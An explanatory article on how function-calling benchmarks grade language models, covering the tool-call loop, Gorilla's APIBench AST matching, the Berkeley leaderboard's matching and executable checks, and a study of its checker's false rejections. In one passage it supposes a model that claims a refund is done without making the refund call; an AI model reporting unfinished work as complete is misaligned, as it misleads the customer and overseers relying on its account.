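# Single-call accuracy and end-to-end execution in function-calling benchmarks

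## How a language model calls a tool and what a test can check

Patil, Mao and colleagues define function calling, or tool use, in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as the ability of a language model to invoke external functions in response to a user's request. A model produces only text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. In a tool call (or function call), the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and a separate program runs the function and returns the result. Assistants that search databases, book flights or edit files work this way.

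Two broad kinds of benchmark measure this ability. Some compare a single written call with a reference answer, without running the call. Others let the model work through a whole task in a simulated or live system and grade the outcome. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026), a survey, describes the field's progress as a move from the correctness of individual calls towards success on complete tasks. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and the steps between the user's request and the final answer help explain why.

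### The calling loop

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes to its support assistant and asks for a refund of their latest order, giving the email address ana@example.com. The model behind the assistant has three tools:

- `find_customer(email)` returns the customer's ID.
- `list_orders(customer_id)` returns the customer's orders, with dates and totals.
- `refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back.

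The model never sees the code of these tools. It sees a tool schema for each, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and parameters. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the schema for `refund` could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
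      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "In US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Both parameters are compulsory, the order number is text, the amount is a number, and the last setting rules out any parameter that the schema does not list. A call that fits this schema is much shorter:

```json
{
  "id": "call_3",
  "name": "refund",
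  "arguments": {"order_id": "O-917", "amount": 18.00}
}
```

Field names vary a little between providers, but the parts of a call are the same. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call also consists of an identifier, a tool name and an object containing the inputs. The identifier matters when the model makes several calls, because it links each result to the call that produced it.

The harness is the program that connects the model to the tools. It shows the model its tools, runs its calls, returns the results and records the run. The exchange for the refund goes as follows.

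1. The harness sends the model the customer's message together with the three schemas.
2. The model writes either an ordinary reply or one or more calls. Here it writes a call to `find_customer` with the email address.
3. The harness runs the function and gets back the customer ID C-204.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model writes a call to `list_orders` with C-204, and the harness runs that too. The result has two entries, oldest first: order O-881 from 3 November, for $42.50, and order O-917 from 21 November, for $18.00.
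6. The model writes the `refund` call above, receives a confirmation, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. This reply contains no call, so the loop ends.

Hu and colleagues trace the pattern to ReAct, an early prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." So if `refund` rejects any amount above the order's total and the schema does not mention this, the model can find out only by trying. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests that developers check whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the information the model gets.

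A loop can also stop early. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes a length limit and a refusal, as well as the ordinary case where the model has finished its answer. Even a normal finish is weak evidence that the task was completed, because a model can write a confident closing message at any point.

The harness affects any test score. By default, OpenAI's models may respond with no call, one call or several, but a developer can require at least one call or force a particular function. A test that forces a call cannot measure whether the model refrains from calling tools when it should. The schema also matters. Anthropic has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with certain schemas of its own, for tasks such as editing files and running shell commands, and reports that the models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Anthropic's *Demystifying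 evals for AI agents* states that an evaluation of an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop) measures the model and the harness together.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools. Anthropic presented this open standard in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as a replacement for building a custom connection for each data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It returns each tool's name, description and input schema when asked to list its tools, and the tool's result when asked to call one. According to the protocol's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

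### Single, parallel, multi-step and multi-turn use

The refund takes three calls in a fixed order. Many requests need only one, which is called single-call use. For example, if a shop employee types "find the customer record for ana@example.com", one call is enough, and every value in it comes straight from the request.

If the employee gives two email addresses, the model can write two `find_customer` calls in one response, before either result comes back. These are called parallel calls. Neither call depends on the other's result, so the harness can run them in any order or at the same time.

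Multi-step use means several dependent calls within one request, and the refund is an example. The model cannot write the `list_orders` call until it has the customer ID, and it cannot write the `refund` call until it has the list of orders. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, give these distinctions a compact form. They write a call as a pair c = (f, a), a function and its arguments, and the result of running it as o. A task then becomes a graph: each call is a node, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second depends on the first one's result. A single call is one node. Parallel calls are several nodes without arrows. The refund is a chain:

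find_customer → list_orders → refund

In this notation the arguments of the final call are a₃ = φ₃(x, o₂), where x is the customer's request, o₂ is the list of orders, and φ₃ is whatever the model does to turn these into an order number and an amount. The model needs both inputs because the word "latest" occurs only in the request, while the order number and the total occur only in the list. A model that takes the first entry without looking at the dates will refund O-881, the wrong order.

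Models that use real tools routinely have to carry values from one call to the next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps no session at the protocol level, so a server cannot rely on the connection to identify which shopping cart a call concerns. The MCP documentation advises servers to return an identifier when they create the cart and to accept it as an argument in later calls, which makes the model responsible for carrying it forward. OpenAI, by contrast, advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that their code already has, and to merge functions that always run in sequence. A shop that followed this advice might offer a single `submit_refund()` with no arguments and let ordinary code pick the order. That would probably be a better product, but the version with three tools is a better test because it leaves the difficult part to the model.

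Multi-turn use means several user messages within one conversation. Ana might forget to give an email address, so the model has to ask for it, or she might write back after the refund to say she meant the other order. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for conversational agents, describes such a conversation as a series of actions, each either a message to the other party or a tool call whose result only the caller sees. Ana can't see the shop's database, so she depends on what the model writes. The term "multi-turn" has no settled meaning, and Anthropic also applies it to a coding agent that makes many calls in answer to a single request.

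### Four questions about one refund

A grader that looks at the refund task can check four different things, and they do not need the same equipment.

| Question | What the grader needs | Can it get an answer without running anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call well formed? | The tool schema | Yes |
| Is it the right call at this point? | A reference call and the results of earlier calls | Yes, if the benchmark supplies both |
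| Does it run? | A working or simulated tool | No, except for errors visible in the call itself |
| Does the customer have the refund, with nothing else changed? | The shop's data after the run | No |

To check whether a call is well formed, the grader parses the text, looks up the tool's name and compares the arguments with the schema. A `refund` call fails if the amount is missing or given as "eighteen dollars". OpenAI offers a strict mode that prevents such errors by reliably making calls fit the schema. But the schema for `refund` accepts any text as an order number, so calls for O-917, O-881 and an order that does not exist all pass.

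Whether a call is correct depends on what came before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a call as correct if the model picks the correct tool, gives valid arguments and makes the call at the appropriate point in the trajectory, which is the full sequence of calls, results and messages in one run. The first step of the refund task is easy to check on paper because the request contains the email address and `find_customer` is the only tool that can use it.

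The `refund` call is harder to check. No reference call can be written from the request alone, because the order number is unknown until an earlier call returns the list. There are two ways to test this step without running the tools. One is to write the earlier results into the prompt, so that the model starts from a correct history that it did not produce. The other is to change the request to "refund $18.00 on order O-917", which supplies every value and turns the last step of a chain into a single call. The benchmark published with Gorilla, a language model fine-tuned to write calls using up-to-date documentation, checks one written call per request without running it. Patil and colleagues check calls statically, by comparing their structure, because that method extends to thousands of functions without anyone having to run each tool.

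Static checking also depends on the test author anticipating every acceptable call. A model might look up Ana's record a second time as a precaution before sending money, which is harmless but matches no reference call. Anthropic lists brittleness to valid answers that depart from the expected pattern as a weakness of code-based graders.

Only execution can fully settle whether a call runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sorts failures into two groups. Protocol errors concern the structure of the request, and a grader with the schemas could predict many of them. Tool execution errors come from the service itself, such as an outage, a value that the service rejects, or a business rule. If another employee refunded O-917 an hour earlier, the `refund` call may fail for a reason that appears nowhere in the call or the schema. MCP recommends that applications pass execution errors back to the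 model, which can then correct itself and try again, so a task can still succeed after a failed call. A successful call is also weak evidence by itself that the task succeeded, since `refund` with O-881 and $42.50 runs without an error.

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, its word for the trajectory, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. State-based grading follows this distinction by judging a run by the data it leaves behind. The test can use a simulated shop with a small database, so no real money is needed. *A Matter of TASTE* uses a version in which a run passes if its final state is equivalent to the one that a reference sequence of calls produces.

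To confirm that nothing else changed, a test has to check more than the records it should find. Anthropic gives a sample test for a refund agent that combines several graders. One looks for required calls, including an identity check and a refund of at most $100. Another checks the data for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. A language model grades the tone of the conversation. As written, the data check names only the expected records, so a run that refunded O-917 and then O-881 could still pass it. Comparing the whole final state with the target would catch the extra refund.

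The accuracy of individual calls does not show whether the model completed the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines tool-use accuracy as the number of correct calls divided by the total number of calls. In the refund task, a model could look up Ana, list the orders, and then write that the refund is complete without calling `refund`. Both calls were correct, so its accuracy is 100%, but Ana has not received her refund. In another run, the model could make the same two calls, try to refund $42.50 on O-917, get an error because the amount exceeds the order's total, and repeat the call with $18.00. Ana receives her refund in this run, although the model's accuracy is only 75% because one of its four calls was wrong.

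## How Gorilla's benchmark checks a single call without running it

A benchmark that asks for only one call avoids the trouble with sequences of calls. In *Gorilla* (preprint 2023, NeurIPS 2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues built such a benchmark, APIBench, to compare their Gorilla model, based on the small open model LLaMA-7B, with much larger language models. The grader looks up each generated call in a database of real ones, and the later Berkeley leaderboard kept the same basic method.

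### The database and the questions

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs. In APIBench, the term means something narrower, a line of Python that loads one pretrained machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, from a public collection called a model hub.

Patil and colleagues collected 1,645 entries from three model hubs. They took all 94 from Torch Hub. They kept 626 of the 801 in the then current version of TensorFlow Hub, dropping those with little or no documentation. HuggingFace hosted about 200,000 models, many of them poorly documented, so they kept only the top 20 in each domain (the kind of task a model performs), which gave them 925. For each entry they stored its domain, the call that loads it, the call's arguments, the software it needs, some example code and any published performance figures.

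GPT-4 then wrote ten instructions for each API, 16,450 in all, using the API's documentation and three worked examples. It was told not to mention the API's name or give hints. One instruction describes a zoo that wants to detect the movement of different animals, and its reference call loads an object detector from TensorFlow Hub. People wrote only 18 examples by hand, six for each hub.

Patil and colleagues set aside 10% of the HuggingFace pairs and 20% of the pairs from the other two hubs for testing, which gives about 190 test questions for Torch Hub. They describe this as a split of instruction–API pairs, not of APIs. With ten instructions per API, a random split puts nearly every API in both the training and test sets, so Gorilla had probably seen most of the correct test calls during training, attached to other instructions, which gave it an advantage over the language models it was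 compared with.

The prompt is short, and CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibench*, which adapts the original graders for another software framework, reproduces it. After the instruction, the prompt asks for a one- or two-line program that calls an API from the named hub. It lists the domains to choose from and asks for the answer in labelled parts, including the domain, the API call and the full code. It contains no tool schema, so in the basic "zero-shot" setting the language model has to rely on its training for what the hub offers and how to load it, whereas the model in the refund example was shown three tools to choose from.

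### Matching a call to the database

The paper explains the grader with a call that loads DenseNet-121, an image classifier:

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The grader converts this call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents code by its parts. Here the tree has a function, `torch.hub.load`, with three arguments branching off it. Comparing the text with a reference letter by letter would reject the same call written with different spacing or with `model=` in front of the second argument. The rest of the procedure, which Patil and colleagues call AST sub-tree matching, runs as follows.

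1. The grader looks for database entries that use the same function. For Torch Hub this narrows down very little, because `torch.hub.load` loads everything there.
2. It compares the arguments that the benchmark lists as necessary for that function. For `torch.hub.load` these are the repository (`repo_or_dir`) and the name of the model (`model`). The example matches the entry for `densenet121` in `pytorch/vision`, and not the one for `densenet161` in the same repository.
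3. It ignores the rest. `pretrained=True` is optional in Python, so it plays no part in the match.

The necessary arguments differ by hub. TensorFlow Hub calls need only `handle`, which identifies the model. HuggingFace calls need the model's name or path, except for calls to the `pipeline` function, which can select a model given only the task.

Ignoring optional arguments keeps the grader from rejecting harmless variations, but it also hides some mistakes. The example would still match with `pretrained=False`, which would load an untrained network that is useless for recognising anything. A misspelled optional argument is also accepted. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* passes any extra arguments to the function that builds the model, which may well reject an unrecognised name.

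A match identifies which API the language model called, but the grader must still check whether that API suits the request. CAMEL-AI's version, which it describes as a modification of the original evaluators, marks the call correct if the matched entry has the same domain as the reference. If the original works the same way, `densenet121` is a correct answer to every Torch Hub question about classifying images, whichever classifier the reference uses. This is a reasonable way to allow for several good answers, though "correct" then means only that the call names the right kind of model. CAMEL-AI's version is also lenient about names. It requires only that the database's argument appear somewhere in the call, so an invented `densenet121_large` would match `densenet121`.

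An experiment by Patil and colleagues suggests how much the domain leaves unspecified. For Torch Hub models with published accuracy figures, they added a minimum accuracy to the request, such as an image classifier that scores at least 80% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. ResNeXt-101 qualifies at 84.2%, but MobileNetV2, at 71.88%, does not. Without documentation, GPT-3.5 got 73.94% of these questions right by the ordinary measure but met the accuracy minimum in only 43.66%. Gorilla's figures were 71.83% and 47.88%.

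### Errors and hallucinations

Every answer falls into one of three groups. Suppose the request is to sort photographs by what they show. The `densenet121` call is correct. A call that loads `fcn_resnet50`, which the paper uses for removing the background from an image, is an error, because the API exists but does a different job. A call for `densenet500` is a hallucination. Patil and colleagues define a hallucination as a call that is not a sub-tree of any API in the database, "an entirely imagined tool" in their words. The three shares add up to one:

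accuracy + error + hallucination = 1

The Gorilla paper's examples of hallucinations are fairly mundane. GPT-4 sometimes used the placeholder `your_model_name`, as if the user had their own model on disk, and sometimes gave HuggingFace the name of an unrelated GitHub repository.

Under this definition, whether a call is a hallucination depends on what the database contains. The Torch Hub database was complete when Patil and colleagues built it, so a call that matched nothing in it was very likely to an API that didn't exist. The HuggingFace database covered only 925 of some 200,000 models, so a valid call could easily be missing. They therefore checked only whether the other language models chose the right domain on HuggingFace, which turns the task into a multiple-choice question, but still required a full match from Gorilla. Because Gorilla's 71.68% and GPT-4's 19.80% on that hub come from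 different tests, the size of the gap has no clear meaning, though Gorilla's test was harder.

### Results with and without documentation

Torch Hub gives a cleaner comparison. Patil and colleagues tested models both zero-shot and with one database record added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use it for reference. They chose the record in three ways: BM25, a standard keyword search; GPT-Index, which uses an OpenAI model to compare texts by meaning; and an "oracle" that always supplies the right record. The table gives percentages from the paper's main results. The language models date from early 2023, so the scores are only of historical interest.

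| Language model | Record in the prompt | Correct | Hallucination | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 38.70 | 36.55 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4 | BM25 | 35.48 | 11.29 | 53.22 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-Index | 59.13 | 1.07 | 39.78 |
| GPT-4 | Oracle | 66.12 | 0.53 | 33.33 |
| Gorilla | None | 59.13 | 6.98 | 33.87 |
| Gorilla | BM25 | 40.32 | 4.30 | 55.37 |
| Gorilla | GPT-Index | 61.82 | 0 | 38.17 |
| Gorilla | Oracle | 67.20 | 0 | 32.79 |

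Without documentation, Gorilla's advantage over GPT-4 comes mostly from hallucinating less; its error rate is higher than GPT-4's. The BM25 rows show the effect of a bad search on GPT-4. Its hallucinations fell by more than two thirds, but its errors more than doubled, so it gave slightly fewer correct answers than before. It probably copied a real call from an irrelevant record. A benchmark that reported only the hallucination rate would have shown a great improvement.

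"Gorilla" in this table refers to two models. Patil and colleagues trained one version on instructions alone and another on instructions with the correct record attached. The zero-shot row comes only from the first version. Without a record, the second scored 0% on Torch Hub and hallucinated every call. Poor search results reduced the first version's accuracy on TensorFlow Hub from 83.79% to 34.30% when BM25 chose the record.

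The oracle rows are the closest to ordinary function calling, where the harness shows the model a schema for each tool. Hallucinations almost vanish in these rows, but about a third of the answers on this hub are still errors, even though the prompt contains the right record. GPT-3.5 and Claude had error rates of 32.08% and 32.79%. On the other two hubs, the four models' error rates with the oracle were between about 2% and 6%. Since four quite different models have similar error rates on this hub, its questions or labels are a more likely cause than the models.

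A second table in the paper gives different zero-shot figures for Torch Hub. GPT-4 scores 54.30% and Gorilla 75.80%, both some 16 points higher than in the main table, while GPT-3.5 drops from 48.38% to 41.93% and now trails GPT-4 instead of leading it. Patil and colleagues do not explain the difference. They ran each experiment with a language model once. With about 190 questions, chance could move each score by roughly seven points in either direction, which is too little to account for 16. The second table was meant to test whether fine-tuning is necessary. On Torch Hub it was not, since GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt also reached 75.80%. On TensorFlow Hub, GPT-4 with three examples came within about six points of Gorilla. The row for GPT-3.5 with three examples must contain a misprint, since it reports 73.11% correct and 72.58% hallucinated.

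### The case for not running the calls

Patil and colleagues had built a system that could execute calls, but they left it out of the evaluation, partly because of the limits on what a test run could prove. Programmers usually check code with test cases, which are inputs with known outputs. But more than 40 models in APIBench's field can classify images, and the DenseNet family alone comes in four configurations. If a language model picks one and the reference names another, test cases are a poor way to tell whether the two are equivalent, because two good classifiers can disagree about a blurry photograph, and even a weak one can match a good one on an easy photograph.

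This argument works well for pretrained models, whose outputs are approximate by nature. It is weaker for a tool like `refund`, where checking the shop's data afterwards shows whether the call was correct.

The Gorilla paper also describes running every answer as impractical in an academic setting. Running a call to a HuggingFace model may require several extra libraries, compatible versions of PyTorch and the graphics card's software, and a card with 40 gigabytes of memory. Matching needs only the text of the answer and the database, so anyone can easily repeat it for a new language model.

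Static matching also depends on a restriction stated in the paper: "we only consider one API call". No task in APIBench requires a language model to use the result of one call in the next.

### One hundred outputs checked by hand

Patil and colleagues tested the grader's reliability by drawing 100 of Gorilla's test-set outputs at random, judging each by hand and trying to run the code.

| Check | Passed, out of 100 |
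|---|---|
| AST matching finds the call correct | 78 |
| A human reviewer finds that it calls the right API | 78 |
| The whole program runs | 72 |

AST matching and the human review rejected the same 22 outputs, so they agreed on every single item.

Besides the call, Gorilla writes commands that install libraries and code that uses the model once it has loaded. Patil and colleagues attribute the six-point gap to this supporting code and to other factors outside the API. In their example, Gorilla is asked about comments on a news website and correctly loads a classifier that rates the sentiment of a text. The classifier returns a label and a single number. The next lines try to pair the words of the label with the number as if the number were a list, and Python stops with an error.

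The example is convincing, but the subtraction behind the six points is less so, because the paper does not report how many of the 72 working programs contained a correct call. A program can run with a wrong call, for example by loading `fcn_resnet50` for the wrong task. The number of programs that failed despite a correct call could therefore be anywhere from six, if all 72 working programs had a correct call, to 28, if all 22 programs with a wrong call ran and only 50 with a correct call did. In the main results, Gorilla's zero-shot mistakes are more often errors than hallucinations on all three hubs, so some of the 22 probably ran, and the number may well be higher than six.

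The sample of 100 also limits the precision of these results. By the usual 95% confidence interval, 78 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 69% to 85%, and 72 out of 100 with a true rate of about 63% to 80%. The perfect agreement between grader and reviewer is stronger evidence, since no disagreement in 100 cases suggests that they would differ on at most about 3% of Gorilla's outputs. The evidence is weaker for rejected calls. There were only 22, so the same calculation allows for the grader being wrong about as many as one rejection in eight.

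All 100 outputs came from Gorilla, which had learned the benchmark's answer format in training. CAMEL-AI's version of the grader extracts the call by searching for the labels `api_call` and `api_provider`. A language model that formats its answer differently could lose points for a good call, and Gorilla's outputs can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The human review also used the same criterion as the grader, whether the output calls the right API. A program that runs to the end may still give the user a useless answer, and the count of 72 does not separate out those cases.

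The paper's opening figure contains a program that a trial run would have stopped. The request is for a way to turn recorded speech into text with Torch Hub, and the figure labels Gorilla's answer "Correct". The first line of the program loads a model:

```python
asr_model = torch.hub.load('snakers4/silero-models', 'silero_sst')
```

The second line passes the recording to a function of `asr_model` named `transcribe`.

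The name `silero_sst` should be `silero_stt`, as it appears in PyTorch's *Silero Speech-To-Text Models* and in the project's own documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. When a repository has no entry under the requested name, PyTorch's loading code stops with the message "Cannot find callable", so the first line fails as printed. It is unclear whether Gorilla wrote the wrong name or someone mistyped it while drawing the figure. AST matching could also have caught the error, because if the database has the correct spelling, `silero_sst` matches nothing and counts as a hallucination.

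If the spelling were corrected, the call would pass the grader's check, but the program would still fail. According to PyTorch's page, the call returns the model, a decoder and a set of helper functions. The user has to prepare the audio with the helpers, run the model and decode its output. In Gorilla's program, `asr_model` would hold all three objects in one bundle, which has no `transcribe` function, so Python would stop at the second line, which AST matching does not examine.

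## How the Berkeley leaderboard grades single calls, by matching and by running them

The group that built Gorilla launched the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in February 2024. BFCL gives the language model a schema for every available function and checks each argument in the call, whereas Gorilla's benchmark provided no schemas and ignored optional arguments. Patil and colleagues have since added multi-turn conversations and web search, but the leaderboard still includes the single-turn questions. For at least its first year, BFCL graded some of these questions by matching and others by running the calls, so many models from that time have a score from each method.

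### The questions

*Granite Code Models* (2024) explains that the main categories differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it has to write. One further category tests whether the model can refrain from calling any function.

| Category | Functions on offer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One call |
| Multiple | Several | One call, to the right function |
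| Parallel | One | Several independent calls |
| Parallel multiple | Several | Several independent calls |
| Irrelevance | None that suits the request | No call |

In the "multiple" category, the checker accepts only one call per question. The name is easy to misread, and even the project's own list of categories (*TEST CATEGORIES*, in a copy from early 2025) describes the category as several function calls in sequence. None of these categories is multi-step like the refund example.

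In August 2024, Patil and colleagues added a second set of questions, called "live". Companies, open-source developers and other users of function calling contributed these questions, whereas experts had curated the original set. "Live" refers to this origin, not that the benchmark calls live tools. The live set has its own simple, multiple and parallel questions, and the checker matches the answers against references in the usual way. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) gives versions of the Bielik model AST scores of about 73% to 77% on the live simple questions.

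The name "live" has misled other researchers. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for tool use, left out the live questions on the grounds that they rely on public APIs whose responses change over time. The BFCL questions that did rely on such APIs were in the original, "non-live" set.

### Matching a call to its reference

A BFCL reference is more flexible than a single call. It lists the accepted values for each parameter, and an empty string in the list means that the model may leave that parameter out. Take the request "refund $18.00 on order O-917", and suppose that `refund` also has an optional `currency` parameter. The reference could look like this:

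```json
{
  "refund": {
    "order_id": ["O-917"],
    "amount": [18.0],
    "currency": ["USD", ""]
  }
}
```

Meta copied the checker's public code into its open-source AI toolkit in 2025, in llama-stack's *feat*. That copy checks a Python question with one expected call as follows.

1. The checker parses the model's text as code. Text that does not parse as a call fails.
2. It counts the calls and rejects any number other than one.
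3. It compares the function's name with the name in the reference.
4. It looks for every parameter that the schema lists as required.
5. It rejects any argument whose name is absent from the schema or from the reference.
6. It compares each argument's type with the schema. A whole number can stand in for a decimal one, but a number in quotation marks cannot.
7. It compares each value with the accepted values. Before comparing text, it converts everything to lower case, turns single quotation marks into double ones, and removes spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^`. Lists must contain the same items in the same order.
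8. If the call omits a parameter that appears in the reference, the checker looks for the empty string among that parameter's accepted values.

The call `refund(order_id="O-917", amount=18)` passes. The name is right, and the call has both required parameters and no unexpected ones. The checker converts the whole number 18 to 18.0, which is on the list. The call leaves out `currency`, which the reference allows.

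The call `refund(order_id="O-917", amount=1800)` passes the first six steps, since 1800 is a valid number, but fails at the seventh because 1800 is not an accepted value. A model might write this call by giving the amount in cents, the unit some payment systems use.

Parallel questions need one more procedure because independent calls can come in any order. In one BFCL question, a user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, which takes three calls to `calculate_sales_tax`. The checker first checks that the model wrote exactly three calls. It then matches each reference call in turn to the first unused model call that passes the steps above. If it finds no match for a reference call, it rejects the whole answer.

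This procedure never reconsiders a pairing, so the order of the model's calls can still occasionally matter. Suppose a user asks for two hotel rooms, one on floor 1 or 2 and one on floor 1. If the model writes the call for floor 1 first, the checker pairs it with the more flexible reference call. The call for floor 2 then doesn't match the remaining reference, which accepts only floor 1, and the answer fails. The same two calls in the opposite order pass. Few questions are likely to have references that overlap like this.

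### Running the calls

The executable categories had the same structure as the others (simple, multiple, parallel and parallel multiple), with a further category for requests to web services. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference is a call to an ordinary Python function:

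```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

The grader runs the model's call and compares the result with that of the reference call, about 0.0013. This accepts some answers that matching would reject. For example, a call with `k=15` and `p=0.4` computes the chance of exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes, which is the same probability. However, the test requires the two results to be exactly equal, so a rounding difference in the last digit could still make the call fail.

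Exact matching does not work for share prices or weather reports, which change between runs. The grader therefore had several rules, and each question specified which one applied.

| Type of result | What the grader required |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The same result as the reference |
| A number that changes with time | A number within 20% of the expected one |
| Data whose contents change | The same type of data, with the same field names or the same number of list items |
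| Reply from a web service | A success code, and the same field names as a stored reply |

The looser rules can pass a wrong call. A weather service asked about the wrong city normally returns the same fields as for the right one, so the reply has the expected structure. The 20% rule fails when the expected number is negative, because the code computes the lower limit as 80% of that number and the upper limit as 120%. For an expected temperature of −10 degrees, the lower limit is −8 and the upper limit is −12. No number can satisfy both, so even the reference call would fail. A comment beside this rule still gives the allowance as 5%, so someone probably loosened it.

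Web services also made the tests harder to run. The code pauses for two seconds before each request to one mapping service, presumably to stay within its limits. Users had to obtain their own keys for some services, and an error message in the code warns that results will be inaccurate without them. In June 2024, *Granite-Function Calling Model* (Abdelaziz, Basu et al.) reported "significant brittleness" in the web-service category because services were unavailable or restricted the number of calls.

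The project's release notes record repeated repairs to the executable categories. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.0)* (2024) lists corrections to the questions and data for executable parallel calls. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025) lists new reference results for the web services and a change that skips the executable categories when a user has no API keys. The project still listed these categories in February 2025.

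The executable tests later dropped out of the standard run. The March 2026 version of the project's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists a key for only one outside tool, the search service that the web-search tests use. Neither the documentation nor the release notes give a date or a reason for the change. The most likely explanation is the effort needed to keep the tests working, given the repairs and the complaints about unavailable services. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still used the simple executable questions in February 2026.

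### Scores from both methods

Abdelaziz and colleagues copied the scores of the leaderboard's top 15 models on 25 June 2024. The models are long out of date, but they are among the few with a published score from each method. These seven show the range, in percent:

| Model | Matching | Running | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.31 | 89.50 | −1.81 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 91.22 | 88.10 | −3.12 |
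| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 89.38 | 81.55 | −7.83 |
| Mistral Medium | 83.76 | 73.47 | −10.29 |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 84.11 | 86.50 | +2.39 |
| DBRX Instruct | 66.62 | 74.92 | +8.30 |
| Snowflake Arctic Instruct | 61.09 | 80.04 | +18.95 |

Ten of the 15 models scored lower when the grader ran their calls than when it matched them, and five scored higher. The average difference is about one point, but individual models' scores changed a great deal. Snowflake Arctic trails Mistral Medium by more than 22 points on matching but leads it by more than six when the calls are run. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports a similar result for a smaller model: Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.25% on matching and 70.01% when its calls were run.

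The two methods graded different questions, so the difference between their scores is not the share of matching calls that break when run. A model could do worse on one set because that set was harder for it. The matching score also covered Java and JavaScript, while the grader ran only Python. Abdelaziz and colleagues doubted whether the Java and JavaScript questions were a fair test of function calling, since they depend on knowing each language's conventions. The looser rules for results that change may also have helped weak models. No published figures separate these causes.

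The grading method can affect a comparison between two models. According to *Granite Code Models*, Granite-8B-Code-Instruct beat CodeLlama-7B-Instruct by 22% when calls were graded by matching but by only 14% when they were graded by running them. *ChatGLM* found that, among its own models, scores from running the calls rose smoothly with model size, while overall accuracy did not.

### Correct answers that the checker rejects

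In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed study of the checker's mistakes. They built a system that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to write the right call. To train it, they had to grade a very large number of calls to private services they could not run. They tried BFCL's checker, studied the calls it rejected, and wrote a more tolerant version. They then graded the same GPT-5.3-chat answers with both checkers, on BFCL's single-turn questions and four other datasets.

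| Dataset | Answers | Accuracy, BFCL's checker | Accuracy, new checker | Only BFCL's rejects | Only BFCL's accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |

On BFCL's own questions, the correction adds only 2.6 points. It matters more for a strong model than its size suggests, because such a model makes few real mistakes. Of the roughly 373 answers that BFCL's checker rejected, the new checker accepts 67, or 18%. Differences of two or three points between leading models could easily come from grading errors like these.

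BFCL's checker is nearly useless on the other datasets. Much of its tolerance comes from BFCL's references, which list the accepted values and mark the parameters that a model may omit. Datasets with a single reference call lack this information. For instance, the checker rejected a call that asked for the top 50 players and left out `page=0`. The schema gives 0 as the default, so the call was correct, but the checker treated `page` as required because it appeared in the reference.

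BFCL's checker can reject correct calls that contain nested structures. In one case, a call to `sync_salesforce_data` contained an object called `authentication_details`, with further objects inside it. The model's argument was identical to the reference but still failed. The checker uses its own names for types, such as `dict` for an object and `float` for a decimal number, and stops with an error on the standard name `object`. It does not recognise `number` either, so every answer would fail with the ordinary schema for `refund`, in which the amount is a `number`.

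Translating the names would not be enough because, according to a comment in the code, the comparison works only for simple dictionaries (objects made up of named values), not for dictionaries inside dictionaries. This was sufficient for BFCL's questions at the time, according to the same comment. Agarwal and colleagues added the missing types and made the checker compare each inner object with its own part of the schema.

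Calls with nested lists of numbers fail for another reason. One call to `find_common_elements` passed three lists of numbers inside a larger list, again exactly as in the reference. But a BFCL reference also puts its accepted values in a list, so the checker treated the three inner lists as alternative answers and would accept only one of them. The new checker uses the schema to determine whether the parameter is a list of lists.

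The remaining fixes concern order and wording. BFCL's checker rejects `["haunted house", "mystery"]` if the reference lists the two search terms in the opposite order. The new checker ignores the order of list items and treats equivalent ways of writing a time as equal. For text of several words, it falls back on a small language model that scores how similar two phrases are, and accepts a score of at least 0.85.

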